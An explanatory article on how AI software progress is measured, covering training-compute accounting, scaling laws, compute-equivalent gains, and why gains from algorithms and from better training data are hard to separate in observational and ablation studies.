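# How much AI progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better data, and why spillovers between fields blur the measurement

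## Compute, algorithms and data: what is being separated

Software progress is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. Most of the literature uses the term "algorithmic progress", which suggests inventions in model design and training methods. Better training data also accounts for some of it, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an early OpenAI attempt to measure the trend, Hernandez and Brown (2020) identified algorithmic innovation, data and the compute available for training as three drivers of AI progress. Compute is the easiest to measure, and most estimates of the other two rely on that measurement.

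### Training compute and the scaling curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists of parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. During training the computer runs text through the model in tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token a little better. For every token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, and about four more to work out the adjustment. Six operations per parameter per token gives the approximation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and many others use:

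C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a developer keeps N and D to itself, an outsider can work from the hardware instead. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, multiply the training time by the number of processors, by their peak speed, and by the fraction of that speed that training achieves in practice, for which they often assume 0.3. Either way the count covers the final training run only. The experiments that came before it are a separate cost.

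More compute buys more ability, and it does so regularly enough to plot. The usual measure on such plots is the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, writes the relation as a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. On logarithmic axes the loss above the floor falls along a nearly straight line with slope −α. This line is the scaling curve, and for language models it is shallow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the exponent at about 0.054, in a version of the formula without the floor. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.054), or about 0.88, and halving the loss would take something like 375,000 times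 the compute. (The law summarizes experiments over a finite range. Different experimental regimes can have different slopes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as a universal theorem.)

### How better software shifts the curve

On a plot where ability rises with compute, better software moves the curve to the left. Anson Ho plots it this way in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. With a new architecture or a better filter on the training text, a developer reaches the same level of ability with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. In Ho's example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) does substantially better than its GPT-3 (2020) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute.

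Researchers can measure the shift vertically, in points on a test, or horizontally, in compute saved, and they mostly choose the horizontal distance. Hernandez and Brown explain that different tests use different units, and that even on one test equal gains can mean very different things. Going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99%, for example, is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%. Measuring compute saved puts all of these gains in the same unit.

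In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call the horizontal distance the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. They applied it to post-training, the stages that shape a model for tasks after its long, general pretraining on a large body of text, but the definition works for any stage.

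A small example shows the steps. Suppose a developer trains a model the old way on 10²² FLOP, and it scores 60% on some test. The developer then trains a model the new way, again on 10²² FLOP, and it scores 66%. Next the developer consults the old method's scaling curve to find the compute at which the old method would also have reached 66%. Say this is 5 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing it by 10²² gives a compute-equivalent gain of 5. (Both methods should divide their compute between parameters and tokens as well as possible. Otherwise part of the 5 is just the repair of a bad division.)

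Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. With the new method, the developer's 10²² FLOP are equivalent to 5 × 10²². If the developer also quadruples training compute the following year, effective compute reaches 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twenty times the starting point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens the effect of better algorithms to having more chips. For the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They rightly present this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper, since the 25-fold figure comes from image classification alone and they suspected that it was too low for frontier systems.

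A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text gave one model a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests. A single number is enough only if the new curve runs parallel to the old one, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports gains that grow with compute.

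### The remainder after compute

Economists have long used a similar quantity in growth accounting. They take the growth of a country's output, subtract the part that growth in capital and labor can explain, and attribute the rest to productivity. They don't observe this remainder directly, so it also includes the contribution of any input they failed to measure, such as better education among workers.

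Algorithmic progress has usually been measured as a remainder in the same sense. Hernandez and Brown describe how Katja Grace did this for chess and Go in a 2013 study of several fields of computing. She estimated from the literature how much playing strength a doubling of hardware added, and credited software with all the improvement that hardware growth did not explain. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines "software" as this kind of remainder in *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The term covers every source of AI progress other than additional compute, including algorithms, data and fine-tuning.

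Whether the remainder includes improvements in data quality depends on the study's design. Hernandez and Brown excluded them by training a series of image classifiers on the same collection of labeled photographs, ImageNet, and recording how much compute each needed to reach the accuracy of a well-known 2012 model. Because the photographs stayed the same, better data could not explain the reductions in compute. Studies of language models that rely on published results can't hold the data fixed in this way, because developers changed the training text along with everything else.

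The mathematics in Ho and colleagues shows where the two get mixed. They begin with a scaling law that has separate terms for parameters and tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the error that comes from having a finite model, and the third is the error that comes from having finite data. They then replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication. For data this is

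D_eff = D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of the model, Y₀ a reference year and β′ a rate that they estimate from the record. If β′ came out such that effective data doubled every year, a model from 2020 with 1 billion tokens would count as the equal of a model from 2018 with 4 billion. The calendar year stands in for everything that the raw counts leave out.

Suppose the text improved by a factor q and training methods got better at using text by a factor u, and together these account for the factor of 4. Effective data is then q·u·D. Only the product q·u enters the equation, so q = 4 with u = 1 gives the same loss as q = 1 with u = 4, or as q = u = 2. If the only evidence about either factor is the year of each model, adding more such models will not separate them. Ho and colleagues list among their limitations that the compute reductions they measure reflect data quality as well as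 algorithms, and that their model cannot separate the two.

Later work mostly still counts algorithms and data together. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, combines "algorithmic and data progress" in a single coefficient for simplicity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which considers using compute efficiency to track the pace of AI research, lists the same attribution problem as a limitation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that tracks the trend, includes data quality in the efficiency gains and notes that people often call these gains algorithmic progress. Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, now thinks that name is probably a misnomer. "Software progress" is a safer term for all the gains that don't come from more compute. "Algorithmic progress" can then refer only to the part that comes from architectures,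 optimizers and training methods.

### Data quantity, data quality and the training recipe

The word "data" covers two different things, and compute accounting already includes one of them, the number of training tokens, D. Each additional token takes about 6N more operations for a model with N parameters, so the effect of training a given model on more text is counted as compute and not as part of the remainder. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared an existing model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with a new one, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens, so 6ND was the same for both models. It did better across a large range of tests, by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU.

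Training on more tokens counts as more compute, but the discovery that models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on is an advance in method. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this ratio cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of that period. A paper about the quantity of data therefore contributed to algorithmic progress without requiring better text.

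Data quality is how much a model learns per token. A team that trained small models on different collections of text, in an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website with the title *pretraining progress is mostly data*, used OpenWebText to represent 2019 and UltraFineWeb to represent 2025. OpenWebText holds pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of UltraFineWeb started from scrapes of the whole internet and trained a classifier to predict which text would actually improve a model. Let two copies of the same model train on 5 billion tokens each, one copy on each collection, and any difference in ability is a difference in data quality. (UltraFineWeb is also far larger, which is why the comparison has to hold the number of tokens fixed.)

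The training recipe is everything about the training method other than the text: the architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the parameters' initial values, and the schedule. The learning rate, for example, sets the size of each adjustment. Newer recipes raise it gradually at the start of training and lower it later, which a developer can do without changing the text.

The line between algorithms and data is not always clear. The classifier behind UltraFineWeb is an algorithm, but it influences the final model only by selecting its training text, so its effect counts as data quality.

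### Why a joint gain has no single split

Even clean experiments may not separate the contributions of algorithms and data. Suppose a new algorithm on the old data gives a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and new data with the old algorithm gives 4. If the two gains were independent, both changes together would give 8, but the researchers measure 6. Perhaps the new algorithm copes better with junk text, and the new data contains less of it. The data then contributes a factor of 4 if it is changed first, but a factor of 3 if the algorithm is changed first.

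The share of a gain credited to the algorithm depends on whether the algorithm or the data changes first. Suppose a new algorithm alone gives a twofold gain, new data alone gives a fourfold gain, and the two together give a sixfold gain. If the algorithm changes first, it gets a factor of 2 and the data gets the remaining factor of 3. If the data changes first, it gets a factor of 4 and the algorithm gets only 1.5. Because these factors multiply, the shares have to be calculated from logarithms, so the algorithm's share when it goes first is log 2 / log 6, or 39%.

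| Order | Credit to the algorithm | Credit to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 2× (39%) | 3× (61%) |
| Data first | 1.5× (23%) | 4× (77%) |
| Average of the logarithms | 1.7× (31%) | 3.5× (69%) |

The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. With two factors and logarithms, the average is a geometric mean, which gives √(2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.7 for the algorithm and √(4 × 3) ≈ 3.5 for the data. The two still multiply to 6. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same rule to accuracy, rather than to logarithms of compute, to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and the number of training images. With three factors, there are six orders to average over. They note that the credits add up to the whole and that the rule treats the factors symmetrically.

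The Shapley rule is therefore a reasonable convention, but it doesn't reveal a true share. The joint gain is 0.75 times 8, the product of the separate gains, and the rule splits this shortfall evenly because the experiment gives no basis for another split. A developer that already owns the new data and wants to know what the new algorithm is worth should use 1.5, not 1.7. The same problem arises outside this toy example. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the yearly gain from changing the recipe and the corpus together is smaller than the product of the two separate gains.

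Researchers who study software progress repeatedly ask what share of it comes from data and how much research effort it took. The effort matters because a given gain means something different if a field had to double its staff and experiments to get it.

Forecasters care about these distinctions because any projection from compute to ability must account for efficiency. *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues that rising efficiency could let developers train dangerous models with too little compute to reach regulators' thresholds. Forecasters also want to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesized runaway in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. That depends on how much additional research effort improves AI software and on whether data would run short. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation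 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* counts better data among the software improvements that could drive one.

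## Estimates from the record of published models

Forecasters usually get their rate of software progress from models that developers had already trained for their own purposes. Researchers collect release dates, training compute and test scores from papers and leaderboards, then work out how much compute it took to reach a given score each year. This is cheap, and it covers models far larger than an academic group could afford to train. But these models weren't trained as an experiment, so researchers have to use statistics to separate the effects of compute, methods and training text.

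### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

One method fits a single equation to a large number of models. Ho and colleagues use the scaling law with "effective" parameters and data, both of which grow with the year of publication. Written out in full, it is

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as a developer adds parameters or tokens. The rates a and b describe how quickly it falls as time passes while parameters and tokens stay the same.

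Ho and colleagues collected about 400 language models and found the date, size, token count and test loss for 231 of them. They then kept at most three models from any one paper. They used a computer to search for the constants that best reproduced the recorded losses. They set E to zero, because the record contains little information about it, and let A and B differ between test texts.

The last step calculates the rate of progress from the fitted constants. Effective data grows at a rate of b/β per year, so it doubles every (β/b)·ln 2 years. In the published fit, b is 0.038 and β is 0.030, so the rate is about 1.27 per year and the doubling time is 6.6 months. The rate for parameters, a/α, is −0.001/0.083, or practically zero. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and effective compute also doubles in about 6.6 months. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation on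 resampled data, the median doubling time was 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months.

Other versions of the equation fit almost as well. Pooling the versions they tried gives a median of 7.5 months, and the paper's headline is that compute needs halve about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold saving per year. Ho and colleagues originally gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the published version it runs from about 2 months, which would be a 64-fold saving per year, to 22 months, which would be 1.5-fold. (Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI puts the wider interval down to updated data. It also mentions a bug in the code, which barely changed the numbers.)

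The effect of data quality is mostly included in b, the constant for growth in effective data. The fitted constants imply that effective data grows about 3.5-fold each year for a fixed number of tokens, but this figure doesn't separate better text from better use of text. If cleaner text lets a smaller model reach the same loss, some of its effect is included in a, the constant for growth in effective model size.

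The assumption of a steady yearly trend is also hard to check. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fit the record about as well. The record therefore can't rule out that gains grow with compute, a rival explanation that experiments can test more directly.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

A simpler method needs no scaling law. The researcher picks a score, finds models with known compute that reach it, and plots their compute against release date. The slope of a line through the points gives the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach that score. If the first model to reach it took 10²³ FLOP and another reached it two years later with 10²², the compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold per year. Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The estimate includes the full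 effect of better data, because a developer with better text reaches the score with less compute.

In their summary for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold depending on the score that models must reach. If the score is easy, an early model could have reached it with a little more compute, so the old algorithms look nearly as good as the new ones. If the score is hard, an early model might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so better algorithms appear to account for almost all of the progress. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 44-fold saving in compute for image classifiers, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, is therefore specific to the score they picked, the accuracy of a 2012 model called AlexNet.

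Ho and colleagues ran the same kind of check on language models. In their first version, the compute needed to match the loss of Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, but the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months. They preferred the fitted equation because these estimates differed and because few later models have both a comparable score and a known compute figure.

With so few data points, one pair of models can produce an absurd slope. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this implies a 5¹²-fold reduction in training compute per year, or about 244 million-fold.

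### What "data" means in the image and text studies

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the equation-fitting method to about a hundred image classifiers. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. They attributed roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These are round numbers, and the underlying estimates vary considerably. Ho and colleagues summarize the same study as giving algorithms 25–70%, compute 30–55% and data 10–30%.

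"Data" here means the number of training images. Better images would not raise the 10%, because they would count among the algorithmic gains that let models learn more from each image. Erdil and Besiroglu assigned less than a quarter of algorithmic progress to that category. But models trained only on ImageNet's fixed collection could not benefit from better photographs, so the low figure for data is partly a result of that setup. Still, Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction in training compute on the same photographs shows that algorithms can improve quickly without more or better data, at least in image classification.

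Developers of language models had no such fixed collection. Ho and colleagues used over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. In their Shapley split, larger models and more tokens account for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. Data appears twice in this split, as the number of tokens ("data scaling") and as everything that helps a model learn more from each token ("data efficiency"). Between a 2012 recurrent network (an older architecture that reads text one token at a time) and GPT-3, they attribute 50% of the improvement to parameters, 26% to extra tokens and 24% to data efficiency. When the comparison starts from a 2018 transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, data efficiency accounts for only 7%.

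These tests measure how well a model predicts encyclopedia and newspaper text, so they capture only some of the benefits of better data. A developer who adds worked mathematics problems to the training text may get a model that reasons much better but predicts Wikipedia no better than before. Adding Wikipedia itself, however, improves the results a great deal. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which including Wikipedia and other high-quality text, while keeping the total amount of data fixed, cut perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so the 32% reduction from this one change in the text is equivalent to almost four years of progress.

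It is unclear how much this distorts the trend. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which was small but ideal for the test. GPT-2's developers left Wikipedia out of the training data, and later developers usually included it. Ho and colleagues expect the effect on their estimate to be minor because most models in their dataset trained on larger collections. They call the direction of the effect somewhat ambiguous.

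Some of the measured gain can be traced to known causes. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute required. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. Correcting the balance between parameters and tokens gave a further factor of at most 1.6 at the scales they examined. (The first version of the paper put this at 2 to 4.) If the two gains multiply, they come to about 15, or only 27% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

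Better data, many smaller changes in method, and how developers ran the tests could all account for some of the rest. Longer context, which lets the model see more of the preceding text, may have lowered the loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. The 22,000-fold figure is also uncertain, because Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their dataset.

### Later estimates from benchmark scores

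More recent studies measure ability with benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, where better data has more room to show. The difficulty is that benchmarks wear out. An old one can't distinguish between two strong models if both get nearly everything right, and a new one can't distinguish between two weak models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

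score = σ(s·(capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and s is a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so on a benchmark with difficulty 1.60 and slope 1, GPT-5 would score about 74%. They fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No dates or compute figures went into the fit, which leaves researchers free to relate capability to both afterwards.

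*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates "catch-up" progress, the reduction in the compute needed to reach a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. This is distinct from progress that moves the frontier. The estimates are the slopes of lines on a graph, drawn at a range of capability levels. Despite the title, the median slope is 16× per year, and Scher expects about 20× for the coming year.

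The table shows these results alongside the older ones. Most of the figures for language models come from a list that Epoch AI compiled, and the row for image classifiers shows yearly savings calculated from doubling times.

| Estimate | Saving in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (image classifiers) | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
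| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| The same, ordinary least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× (range of estimates) |
| Scher, 2025, overall expectation | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, 2026, personal guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

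Ho's guess covers all training compute, including post-training. The other estimates for language models mostly miss post-training because developers publish little about it. Ho adds that his guess could easily change from one day to the next.

The highest rates come from benchmark scores. This is weak evidence that better data helped with reasoning and coding more than with predicting Wikipedia, because the benchmark studies cover more recent models, some of the gains they measure come from post-training, and developers sometimes train specifically for well-known benchmarks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's central estimate is also no higher than the 2024 one.

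The residuals may already reflect training for particular tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They take this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. If so, a company's choice of training data could look like a large saving on one test and none on another.

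Scher's steep slopes don't seem to depend on a few odd models. One worry in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* was that the slopes were steep because of models like Grok, which are poor starting points for a comparison. Three capability levels that contain no such models still had slopes of 16× to 26× per year. Distilled models also distort the estimates, since the usual count of compute leaves out the larger model whose outputs they learned from.

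The agreement among the low-end estimates is weaker support than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time next to a guess of about 4× per year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the price of running models fell, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, rather than how fast the compute needed for training fell.

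### When software quality and budgets are related

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is hard to believe, and that developers choose how much to scale partly on the basis of how good their software is. He adds a term ε for how far a developer's software is ahead of or behind the trend. With the parameter term and the irreducible loss left out for simplicity, the equation in logarithms is

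ln L = ln B − β·ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

The researcher can see L, D and Y but not ε. Suppose the developers with the most data also have the best software. Their loss is lower for two reasons, and the regression attributes some of the benefit of better software to the extra data. The fitted β comes out as

β·(1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V)

where V is the variation in ln D that remains after removing its time trend. The covariance is positive in this case, so β comes out too large. The yearly rate of progress is b/β, and it comes out too small. So if well-funded developers have better software, the true rate is higher than the published one.

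A developer with very good software may instead be ahead of its competitors with a modest amount of data and see no reason to add more. The covariance is then negative, and the published rate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the real dataset sizes and dates, a true growth rate of 45% per year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much software quality varies between developers.

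Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed suggest that the published rate is too high. In these experiments β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues originally estimated about 0.04 from the record. If selection explains the whole gap, they overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a 2.8-fold yearly saving shrinks to about 12% per year. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap instead to most of their models falling in a range of compute where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes, but Ho now describes the objection as potentially quite devastating.

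The direction of the bias depends on how software quality varies between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate this variation from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They convert scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, into log-odds, regress these on log compute, release period and developer, and treat the residual as specific to the model. Dividing an effect by the coefficient on log compute gives the log of the equivalent compute multiple. The effect of the last period is 0.692 and the coefficient is 0.789, so progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5×, which is roughly 3.5× per year.

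Their results support Whitfill's premise. Every major developer used compute more efficiently than the small developers did, from 2.3× for DeepSeek to about 61× for the most efficient. Even among models from the same developer, efficiency differed by 41× between the 90th and 10th percentiles after adjusting for release period, so one value per year can't describe software quality.

They don't settle the direction of the bias, though. Major developers train most of the largest models and are more efficient than small developers, which points to a positive correlation and an understated rate. But among developers, those that train larger models tend to be less efficient, although that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The regression also removes only constant differences between developers, so if a company's small models are unusually efficient for their size, the original problem remains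 among that company's models.

The 7.5× estimate is also less stable than it looks. The effect of the middle period is 0.702, slightly larger than that of the last period, so the fit shows no shared progress after the middle period. Among major developers, the published coefficients imply about 1.7× for the smaller half of the models and about 51× for the larger half. Each half has only 61 models, and the effect for the smaller models is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but such a wide range makes it hard to apply any single rate to the whole field.

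Mertens and colleagues' best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last, which by their count used about 5,000 times as much compute. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds between the two. Extra compute raised it by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the change of developer by 0.3, while model-specific effects lowered it by 1.3. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so they used an outside estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, about 0.8 of the 2.9 should be attributed to model-specific effects instead. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source, compute was still the dominant factor.

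The 10–20% is a share of performance, including the part due to compute, so it isn't an upper limit on data's share of software progress. Extra tokens count as compute, while the effect of better text can appear anywhere in the remainder. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets among the developer-specific advantages, but a public dataset that everyone adopts would count as shared progress, and one used for a single model would count as specific to that model.

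The same study helps to explain why a line drawn through the models that needed the least compute can give such a high rate of progress. The line mixes progress over time with differences between developers. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) fell about 50-fold, and progress shared across developers accounted for 7.5-fold of that. The first model in the comparison came from Google and the last from Nvidia, and the change of developer contributed about as much as shared progress did. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

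### Parameter efficiency, data efficiency and the share of data

Ho and colleagues' equation has separate rates for parameters and data, so it seems to show whether progress came from better use of parameters or of text. Nearly all the estimated gain was in data efficiency. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says this fits the view that better text drives progress, but he considers it weak evidence.

The two rates are hard to estimate separately. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation on resampled data, a high rate for parameters came with a low or negative rate for data, and vice versa. The sum of the two rates varied much less and was positive in about 95% of the fits. The rates probably trade off because larger models were usually trained on more tokens, so the record has few cases that would separate the effects of model size and data. Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure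 sometimes moved most of the gain to parameter efficiency, though the overall rate was much more stable.

Even a reliable split between the two rates would not measure data quality, since better text and better algorithms can each raise either one. The record of published models is reasonable evidence that compute needs have fallen several-fold per year, with wide error bars, but it puts no useful upper or lower limit on the share due to data in language models.

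More models of the same kind would narrow the error bars but would not separate the effect of data from that of the training recipe. To estimate the share due to data, researchers would need many pairs of models that differ in training text or training recipe, but not both, and developers seldom publish such pairs. Labeling each training dataset would only partly help, because developers with good datasets may also have good recipes. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms, or running experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute or the algorithm.

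## Experiments that change the algorithm and keep the data fixed

Researchers can train models with different algorithms on the same text and measure how much compute each change saves. This is useful because the highest rates of progress estimated from published models are hard to reconcile with what developers actually changed. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At a tenfold saving per year, his best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, but the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

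Hans Gundlach and colleagues report the main experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a separate study from their estimate of falling prices mentioned above. They wanted to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published models. In ablation experiments, they removed one component from a model and measured how much more compute the model then needed. In scaling experiments, they trained several designs at many sizes and compared how quickly their losses fell. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, C4, and used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so better data can't explain any of the differences.

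### Removing one component at a time

Suppose a modern model reaches a certain loss with 10¹⁵ FLOP. A researcher replaces its method of encoding word order with an older one, retunes the learning rate, and trains the altered model until it reaches the same loss. If this takes 1.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44. Without retuning, the altered model might do badly only because its learning rate was chosen for the original.

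Gundlach and colleagues ran such an experiment on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion). They measured the compute needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach.

| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which lets the network compute more than weighted sums | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
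| Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Applied after each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Any of three common schedules | Under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

None of these reaches 2×, and multiplying them together overstates their combined effect. The team built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation function, word-order encoding, normalization and schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains gives an expected efficiency gain of 3.55× for the modern version over this one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent design that many language models used before 2017. Multiplying the single gains gives 21.7× for that comparison, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

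They attribute this to components being suited to one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping engines in the modern car would overstate how much engines have improved. An old component in a modern Transformer may hurt performance for the same reason.

Multiplying ablations probably overstates progress, but it isn't clear by how much, because the evidence is a little weaker than the two comparisons suggest. The 21.7× prediction already includes the 3.55×, so the second shortfall mostly repeats the first. The 1.33× comes from lines fitted to many training runs. When the team used individual training curves instead, the four changes together saved 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

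The ablations explain less than a factor of 10 at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from the literature that inventions they didn't test account for less than another factor of 10. Together, these explain less than 100× of the 22,000× they were trying to explain.

### Gains that grow with compute

An ablation at one size can't reveal whether the gain would be the same in a larger model. For this the team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate for each design. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the irreducible part and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward:

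L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

If two designs have the same slope α, the gain from switching is the same at every scale. The two Transformers come close to this, and so do Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. But the LSTM's slope is clearly shallower. Setting its loss equal to the modern Transformer's gives

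39.7·C_L^(−0.067) = 86.2·C_T^(−0.093)

where C_L and C_T are the compute that each needs to reach that loss. Solving for the ratio, C_L/C_T grows in proportion to C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or roughly C_T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 (after subtracting the 1.9), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times.

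A poorly tuned LSTM would exaggerate all of these numbers. The team took its settings from strong 2017 work on LSTMs and checked that two layers did worse than one. They also turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, because doing so lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. With better settings at the larger sizes, the LSTM might have a steeper slope, which would make the Transformer's advantage grow more slowly.

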